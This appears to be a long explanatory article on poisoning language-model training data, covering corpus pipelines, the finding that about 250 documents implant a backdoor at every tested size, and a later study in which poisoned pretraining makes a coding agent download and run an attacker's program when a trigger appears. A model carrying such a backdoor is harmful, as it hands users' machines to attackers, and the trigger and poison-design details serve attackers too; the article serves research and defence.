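# Small numbers of poisoned training documents and the difficulty of finding them

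## Training corpora, poisoned documents and backdoors

Data poisoning is planting text in a language model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer does not want. A large language model learns to predict text from a training corpus, most of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers therefore train on billions of pages that nobody has read. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents could implant a simple hidden behaviour at every model size they tried. If that holds generally, anyone who wants to confirm that a corpus is safe has to find a few hundred documents among billions.

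A document is one item of training text, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of code. A poisoned document is one that somebody wrote or altered to make a model learn unwanted behaviour. Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Token totals are only roughly comparable between corpora. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a Romanian corpus, points out that the count depends on the software that splits the text as well as on the text itself. Document lengths vary even more. In the web corpus behind *K2-V2* (2025), an openly documented model, documents average 544 words and range from 40 to 100,000.

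### From web page to trained model

When building a training corpus, many developers start with the archive of Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and gives the results away. Its crawler is a program that follows links and saves the code of the pages it finds. The August 2026 crawl took two weeks and holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so the archive has no earlier copy of roughly a third of the pages for comparison.

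Most companies keep the next steps private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers for each stage. The team took 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024, and used software to extract the text from each page's code. They then used rules to coarsely filter 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist removed spam and adult addresses. Other rules dropped pages that were too short or too long, full of symbols, repetitive, or stuffed with common spam phrases, and a small classifier kept only English. About 38.8 billion documents remained, a cut of about 85%.

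The team then removed duplicates. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies, which a computer finds by reducing each text to a short code and matching the codes. For near-copies, it used MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of documents to avoid comparing every pair in full. A last pass cut repeated passages out of the pages. The web pool then held 9.7 billion documents.

If the bicycle page has passed the earlier steps, it gets a topic and a quality score. The quality classifier learned to distinguish explanations and chatbot conversations from general web text, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful answer. The score doesn't measure whether the page is true or why somebody wrote it. The team then sampled from the scored pages, leaving out the lowest-scoring ones and repeating the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The number of poisoned documents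 in a corpus may therefore differ from the number of times training includes one.

The order of these steps is fairly standard. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a newer model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes applying rules, deduplication and model-based quality filtering to crawls up to October 2025. Nearly all of this is content review, which judges documents by their text. The exception is the blocklist, a small piece of provenance control, which admits, weights or excludes data by its source, custody or date, regardless of its text.

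Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to predict better. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. The Olmo team used example answers for the model to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything up to post-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

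### Backdoors and ordinary testing

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a string of characters or a situation. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied makes a model switch to German when English text ends with a set phrase. Without the phrase, the model continues in English, so someone who never types it has no reason to suspect anything.

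Poisoned documents can also bias a model's answers towards, for instance, one brand of printer for every user, without any trigger. A tester can discover this bias just by asking about printers.

Backdoors get past ordinary testing because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger. A developer scores the model on a fixed set of benchmarks (the Olmo team's suite for its base models has 43 tasks), and a backdoored model answers them much as a clean one would. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models that produced gibberish after a trigger. They detected gibberish by measuring how improbable the output was according to a separate model, and without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on this measure.

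Guessing the trigger phrase is not realistic. The Qwen3.8 model's vocabulary of 248,077 tokens, as counted in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), allows about 15 quadrillion different three-token sequences. Close guesses don't help much either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that only resembled the trigger, their models generally stayed in English.

### How large the corpora are

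The largest open collections now hold tens of billions of documents. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) contains about 30 trillion tokens of web text in nearly 200 languages, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) contains 24 trillion tokens. The table compares them with the Olmo 3 pretraining data, both the cleaned pool and the training mix drawn from it.

| Corpus | Reported by | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
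|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | Oepen and colleagues | 29 billion | about 30 trillion | about 1,000 |
| Essential-Web | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 23.6 billion | 24 trillion | about 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 pool | Ettinger and colleagues | 9.97 billion | 9.31 trillion | about 930 |
| Olmo 3 training mix | Ettinger and colleagues | 3.87 billion | 5.93 trillion | about 1,500 |

The last column simply divides tokens by documents. It runs high for the training mix partly because the mix repeats some documents.

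Outsiders know much less about the models most people use. Even developers who let anyone download a model's parameters rarely disclose what it was trained on, which *Essential-Web v1.0* criticizes. Qwen3's developers reported a total of 36 trillion training tokens, but *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found no published total for the later Qwen3.8.

A source's share of a training corpus can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Academic PDFs are about 2% of the documents in the Olmo 3 training mix but almost 14% of its tokens. A poison rate, the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit is given. The poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents, avoids this ambiguity.

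How much text a model should get depends on its size, and the usual yardstick comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. With a fixed computing budget, then, a developer can have a bigger model or more text, but not both. The team trained over 400 models to see which split gave the best predictions, fitting their error with the formula

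L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model could remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows, so using the whole computing budget on either one leaves the other term large. The best split turned out to raise both in about equal proportion, so that a model with twice the parameters is trained on twice the tokens. Chinchilla, built to test this with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget.

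Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the source of the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model that follows this rule is called "Chinchilla-optimal". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever interpretation they used.

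The rule is a guide to spending a training budget and doesn't limit how much text a model can use. Developers now routinely go far past it because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The larger Olmo 3 model had about 170. The 2025 poisoning experiments used 20, so their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens. A commercial model of that size would probably be trained on many times more clean text.

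### Why percentages were reassuring

Before those experiments, researchers usually stated the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. The clearest example is the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, which was the first to follow poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poison in each model had one of four aims: to make it produce gibberish, repeat the contents of the prompt or comply with harmful requests after a trigger, or to make it favour certain products or false facts without a trigger.

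Three of the four effects were still measurable after post-training. Safety training overwrote the fourth, compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, so the team reran it with progressively less poison and found that it persisted even when only 0.001% of training tokens were poisoned.

If an attack needed 0.1% of the training data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens. That is about 155,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments. The attacker would need 3.5 million such documents for the Olmo 3 training mix and 21 million for the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3. Developers would therefore become safer by training on more data, which they were already doing.

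Poison on that scale would also be easy to find by chance. If the poisoned documents are of ordinary length, someone who reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents should find about ten.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data by tampering with a single widely used source. But their experiments could not show whether the percentage of poisoned tokens mattered or the number. All five model sizes trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and lowering the percentage also lowered the number. Souly and colleagues made this criticism and varied the two separately.

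The 2024 numbers look less reassuring in hindsight. The gibberish backdoor survived when poison made up 0.001% of the 100 billion training tokens. That is one million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length used a year later.

### Audits and filters

The number of documents a filter removes doesn't show how much unwanted text gets through. The Olmo 3 rules alone removed more than 210 billion documents, but judging what they missed requires knowing their recall, the share of poisoned documents that they find. Measuring recall takes a set of documents already known to be poisoned.

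A corpus audit examines training data to support a claim about what the data does or does not contain, without necessarily removing anything. The auditors therefore have to specify which data the audit covers, what they looked for and how wrong they might be.

Oepen and colleagues carried out a small audit in which fluent speakers of 23 languages read randomly chosen documents, 348 per language on average. They marked pornography, leftover page clutter, unnatural text and text in the wrong language. For English, the 95% confidence intervals were 29% to 43% of documents for clutter and 0% to 2% for pornography. The results of an audit like this depend heavily on its definitions. For example, one reader of Czech marked 34% of the texts as unnatural, while another marked 1%.

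Models can now process every document in a training corpus, so developers don't have to rely on sampling. Essential AI ran a small model over all 23.6 billion of its documents in about a week on 512 processors. The model labelled the documents by attributes such as topic, page type and quality, and these labels support the claim, for example, that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the web text. The model had not been trained to recognise poison, so its labels provide no evidence about whether documents are poisoned.

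The HPLT sample has a different shortcoming, its low resolution. The corpus contains 18 billion English documents, so an upper limit of 2% still allows for 360 million. Such a limit is useful to someone worried about pornography, but it is no use for detecting 250 poisoned documents, which would be one in every 72 million.

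## The 2025 experiments: about 250 documents at every size tested

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while they trained larger models on more clean text. This let them separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and described it as the largest investigation of data poisoning up to that time.

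### The main experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random among the clean ones. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of clean text from that of model size. That gives eight combinations of model and text, or 24 with the three poison counts. Because training runs vary by chance, the team trained each of the 24 with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

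The team reused the gibberish backdoor from the 2024 study because they could measure it on a half-trained model. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training for that task, so following 72 models as they learned would have been much more expensive.

To test a model, the team had it continue 300 excerpts of clean text, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens it is

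perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that a language model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. If every token had a 1-in-20 chance, the perplexity would be 20. Without the trigger, continuations from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models stayed below about 30. The team counted the backdoor as working when the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because by that point the text was noticeably garbled.

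This measure differs from an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the backdoor works. The average could in principle rise because of complete collapse on some excerpts and none on others. But the rises were so large that the choice of 50 as the cut-off hardly matters.

The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

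In Anthropic's charts, the four model sizes responded differently to 250 documents. The smallest model was the last to pick up the backdoor, about three quarters of the way through training, and finished with the smallest rise, about 240. The two largest started to respond a little after the halfway point and reached rises of 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the differences mostly disappeared. All four models picked up the backdoor between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and finished with rises of roughly 355 to 460.

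Since the team spread the poisoned documents evenly through training, the point at which a backdoor appears shows roughly how many of them the model had trained on by then. Perplexity started to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents for the two largest models, 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model, and 150 to 250 for the smallest. This backdoor therefore starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and for the larger models the threshold may be not far above 100. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents may have had slightly too few for the backdoor to work.

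### From a count to a rate

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000. It is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens.

K poisoned documents averaging L tokens each make up a fraction K × L / D of a corpus of D tokens. If K and L stay the same, the poison rate is inversely proportional to D. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents each model would have needed if the poison rate had to match the smallest model's.

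| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The larger models had both more parameters and more clean text, so the comparison across sizes alone can't separate their effects. Extra text could weaken a backdoor while extra parameters make it easier to learn, and the two effects might have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data changed only the amount of text. In both of the smaller models, perplexity started to rise after about the same number of poisoned documents with half, the usual or double the amount of text. So clean text made little difference by itself, at least over a fourfold range.

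### A second backdoor and a wider range of dilution

Training 72 models from scratch is expensive, and for the next experiments Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved at various points in training). They took the version with 6.9 billion parameters and resumed its training with poisoned documents added. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, which is a more specific change than a collapse into gibberish and is easy to score. The attack success rate here is the share of continuations generated with the trigger present that switched language.

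Pythia processes a batch of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and then adjusts its parameters once, which is called a gradient step. Starting from the halfway checkpoint, the team trained for 300 steps at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% of sequences. They varied both how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned. At the lowest rate, a model had to process 50 times as much text as at the highest to encounter the same number of poisoned sequences. The attack success rate nevertheless depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had encountered, rather than on the poison rate.

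The team also tested whether the amount of clean text a model has already been trained on matters. They took checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. All three switched language reliably after about four such batches.

Poisoning had almost no effect on the model's ordinary abilities. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original. Right after poisoning, it sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have given a clue to a tester who happened to try one. Further training on clean text soon removed most of these mistaken reactions but removed the backdoor much more slowly.

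### Fine-tuning with up to 100 times more clean data

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually to make a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It takes little enough compute that the team could vary the amount of clean data by a factor of 100. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the median attack success rate over five runs.

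The large increase in clean data came from harmless instructions. For every poisoned example, the team included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They therefore did not test what happens when correct refusals greatly outnumber poisoned examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. This model needed more of them than Llama did. The team could not say why, and OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest. With only one to three runs per setting, the team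 could easily have missed small differences between the sizes.

The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the clean data did. With 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The word "near-constant" in the study's title fits a formula from these experiments. The team let a program search for simple equations relating the attack success rate to the number of poisoned examples β and the total number of examples n. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, it found

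attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β gives

β = log[ log(n/2) / log(1/s) ] / log(1/0.9)

where s is the success rate that one wants to reach. The total n appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five poisoned examples to the number needed, whatever the value of s.

The formula describes the trend better than it predicts exact numbers. It predicts 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, well below the 50 to 90 the team measured, perhaps because they rounded the constants. They warn that many equations fit the data about equally well and that small changes to the data can change which one fits best. The best equation for the Pythia experiments didn't include dataset size.

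### How the backdoors faded

Training on clean text after the poison did weaken the backdoors. The attack success rate slowly fell as the team trained poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, around 3.6 billion tokens. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though the backdoor had worked almost every time in all the models before the clean training. The attack success rate in one model dropped faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the team did not try to explain the pattern.

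Order mattered in fine-tuning as well. When all the poison came at the beginning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. When it all came at the end, the backdoor worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate had not shrunk to almost nothing by then. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor in a fresh model but not in one that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, and the team could not explain why. Clean data can apparently sometimes make a backdoor harder to learn, which is a small exception to the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

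The team also tried to remove the German backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for a real chatbot's safety training. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted exactly the behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely.

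### Why the number might stay constant

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text in their training data by learning from fewer examples, and they cite earlier fine-tuning research in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. They did not test this explanation separately. Their closest comparison is between the 600-million-parameter model trained on double the usual text (24 billion tokens) and the 2-billion-parameter model trained on half the usual text (20 billion). The larger model learned the backdoor after somewhat fewer poisoned documents, but the ranges overlap.

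Research on memorisation offers a better test of both effects. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data, some once and others up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. But at the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. So dilution does reduce memorisation, and Wei and colleagues recommend it to protect sensitive data.

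That is hard to reconcile with a general law that only the number of poisoned documents matters. A plausible reason for the difference is that the backdoors are so simple. To recite a passage, a model has to store a long series of particular words, and other text on similar subjects may interfere with them. The gibberish backdoor is a single rule attached to a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so almost nothing in that text contradicts it. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the number of documents needed is most likely to stay constant for backdoors with rare triggers, and less likely to do so for poison that has to compete with clean text on the same subject.

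Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that learning depended even more sharply on the share of the training data. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It started to learn them when their share rose above roughly 30%.

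Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model can store only so much, and training fills that space with whatever reduces prediction error most. The model learns general patterns of language instead of facts that appear too rarely. Larger models start to learn such facts when they make up a smaller share of the training text. In this experiment, 320,000 biographies competed for space, whereas a backdoor is one short rule. A model with billions of parameters can probably store it using little of its capacity, so the backdoor's share of the text may never become the limiting factor.

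Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and simple two-layer neural networks. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof doesn't predict how many poisoned documents they would take, but it shows that a backdoor doesn't always need some minimum share of the data.

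### Documents, tokens or gradient steps

Souly and colleagues' other proposed explanation is that a model may have to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. If so, 250 would be the number of steps, which happened to equal the number of documents.

In the main experiment, the number of poisoned documents is almost impossible to separate from the number of gradient steps that include one. If the batches were as large as Pythia's, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 124,000 of them. With 250 documents scattered at random among that many batches, it's unlikely that even two would share a batch, so each document would contribute to its own gradient step. The number of poisoned tokens also rose with the number of documents, because the team made all the documents in the same way and didn't vary their typical length.

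The Pythia experiments separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of the number of training steps by filling 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poison. When batches held more poison, the model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor but slightly fewer steps. A second poisoned sequence in a batch therefore helps less than the first, as the team's explanation would predict. It still helps, though, because four batches were enough when they contained only poison, so the number of steps needed isn't constant either. Those four batches held about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250.

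The team did not plan these experiments to test the explanation, and they leave it open. They also expect real poison to be spread so thinly that crowding wouldn't matter. In that case, the number of separate times a model trains on poisoned text is probably the best unit, and the number of documents is a reasonable substitute as long as they are short and each appears once.

Neither condition is guaranteed in a real corpus. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one poisoned page into the training data "could always simply make the webpage bigger". A page of 420,000 tokens would contain as much poisoned text as all 250 documents. Nobody tested whether it would work as well, and that may depend on how a developer splits long documents and whether the pieces end up in different batches. The experiments also don't show whether a repeated page, like those in the Olmo 3 mix, counts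 as much as a new one. An auditor who looks for 250 separate documents could miss a smaller number of long or repeated ones.

The number of poisoned examples needed also varies widely between setups. The German backdoor took 50 to 90 examples in GPT-3.5-turbo and thousands of sequences in fully poisoned Pythia batches. The evidence for a constant number applies within a setup, where the model, the behaviour and the training method stay similar while the clean data grows. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor, for which the team tested no counts between 100 and 250.

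### How far the result reaches

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, also found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data. However, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, compared with about 250 documents in the 2025 experiments.

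Other kinds of damage depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed C × ε^a, where C and a varied with model size and training length. They didn't measure backdoors, so this doesn't conflict with the constant count for those attacks. But an attacker who wanted to make a model worse in general would need more poison as the corpus grew. Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack, as in a fine-tuning case documented in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), where diluting the poison increased its effect.

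Souly and colleagues are fairly cautious about how far their result extends, since they studied simple backdoors and did not put their models through realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or getting around safety training. Earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to implant than gibberish. The experiments also start with poisoned documents already in the training data. An attacker would first have to get them past a developer's filters, and gibberish is relatively easy to filter out.

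The experiments are also limited by the amount of clean text they used. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models pretrained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The larger total is about 127 times the 260 billion tokens in the largest poisoning run, and 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.0000013% of it. The main experiment covered a 43-fold range, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Applying the result to a current frontier model therefore means extrapolating over a wider range than the experiments covered.

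Current models also tend to train on far more text for their size than the 10 to 40 tokens per parameter that the team used when training from scratch. In the fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect, which makes it less likely that dilution suddenly starts to matter at higher ratios. But fine-tuning starts from a finished model and uses thousands of examples, so these results are weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens. A modest increase in the number of poisoned documents needed at that scale, say from 250 to 1,000, would be compatible with all the team's measurements and would make little practical difference to someone searching billions of documents.

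### The case for publishing

Publishing the result carried a risk, because attackers who had assumed they would need millions of poisoned documents could now try with a few hundred. Souly and colleagues respond that the attacks they used were already public, that they released no code or data, and that they did not show a backdoor surviving the full training of a real chatbot.

The main argument for releasing the results is that an attacker has to settle on the poisoned text before training, and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model with whatever methods are available. For this reason Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". It also argues that knowing the exact number of documents is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting their text into a particular training set at all. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining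 backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives a similar reason for the release, which is to make the risk known and encourage developers to protect their models.

Moving second helps developers only if they can find the poisoned documents, which is difficult when there are so few. And if the main obstacle for attackers was always access rather than the number of documents, learning that the number is small should alarm developers somewhat less. Still, publishing the finding seems justified, because an attacker could have tried a few hundred documents without reading any research, while a developer who assumed the rest of the training data would dilute them had no reason to look for them.

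## Whether small counts suffice for harder behaviours and survive later training

Press accounts of data poisoning tend to merge three claims: that a small number of documents can implant some backdoor, that it can implant a dangerous one, and that the backdoor survives the rest of training. The 250-document result is good evidence for the first claim. But the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment produced gibberish, which does little harm, and they did not turn their pretrained models into assistants. The experiment therefore does not show whether a few hundred documents could implant something dangerous or whether post-training would remove it. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, covered a medical poisoning experiment with the caption that "the entire thing falls apart", although the researchers had measured a 4.8% increase in harmful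 content.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of the Qwen3 design with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, which could give the attacker control of the user's machine.

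Post-training used only clean data and followed the same order as Olmo 3's. The models first learned to imitate about 144,000 example answers, nearly half for terminal work. They then trained on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers to learn safe behaviour, and finally on 200 terminal tasks with reinforcement learning. For the largest model, post-training took about 17 hours, after four and a half days of pretraining.

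The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help. The test requests used file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. Paths from those documents worked no better, so the models had learned the general pattern.

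For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 requests and let the agent try each one 32 times. The table gives the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
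| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. This emphasis is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user is affected. The single-attempt figures are a better measure of the risk to a particular user in a particular session, and they are low for the rare string.

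Successes were also concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of requests would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The backdoor worked roughly one time in six on those requests and never on the rest.

A language model checked a sample of the commands and judged that 98.5% of those from the ordinary string and 93.7% of those from the rare string would download and run the attacker's program. Models trained without poison never wrote the command.

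The gap between the triggers is harder to interpret, because the team tested them on different requests. They tested the file path on setup requests, where downloading and running a program is a fairly natural response. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and excluded any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the gap may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The checks without a trigger also used ordinary terminal tasks, so they don't show how often the agent would run the attacker's command during a setup request that mentions a different company.

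Training runs with identical settings also gave widely different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but three runs per size are too few to show precisely how steeply.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage made it more visible. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary string worked on an average of 30.2% of requests after pretraining, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This rose to 92.0% after the model was trained to imitate example answers, and the two later stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model does not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands, and that clean post-training makes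 the backdoor easier to trigger by teaching the model this format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model, even with the right trigger, could therefore badly underestimate the problem.

Ordinary tests gave no warning either. On standard benchmarks, the pretrained 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without.

The attack success rates above are for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. At 4 billion parameters, the other style reached 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one, even with 32 attempts. This less effective style also had a distinctive format that a filter could look for, so a developer who filtered on that format would mostly remove poison that barely worked. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough, and that filtering is even harder because the more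 effective style has no recognisable format.

### How many documents the harder backdoor took

Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus's tokens took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the 2025 experiments. The main result is therefore evidence that a dangerous backdoor can survive post-training, but it doesn't show whether a small number of documents can implant one.

The team retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with smaller amounts of poison to find out how little was enough. They used the rare string and did one run at each amount.

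| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent wrote the attacker's command in about 22 of 32,000 attempts, spread over 14 of the 1,000 requests. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. The command contains a specific address that a model is very unlikely to produce by chance, so the poisoning did have an effect. But the effect was small, and the attack worked slightly less well with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

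The success rate of roughly 92% required about 200 times as much poison as the survival at 0.0005%, and it was for the other trigger. The paper's abstract gives both results in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that 2,500 documents produce a backdoor that works nine times out of ten.

These runs can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The corpus stayed at 100 billion tokens, so reducing one always reduced the other. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues had the same limitation.

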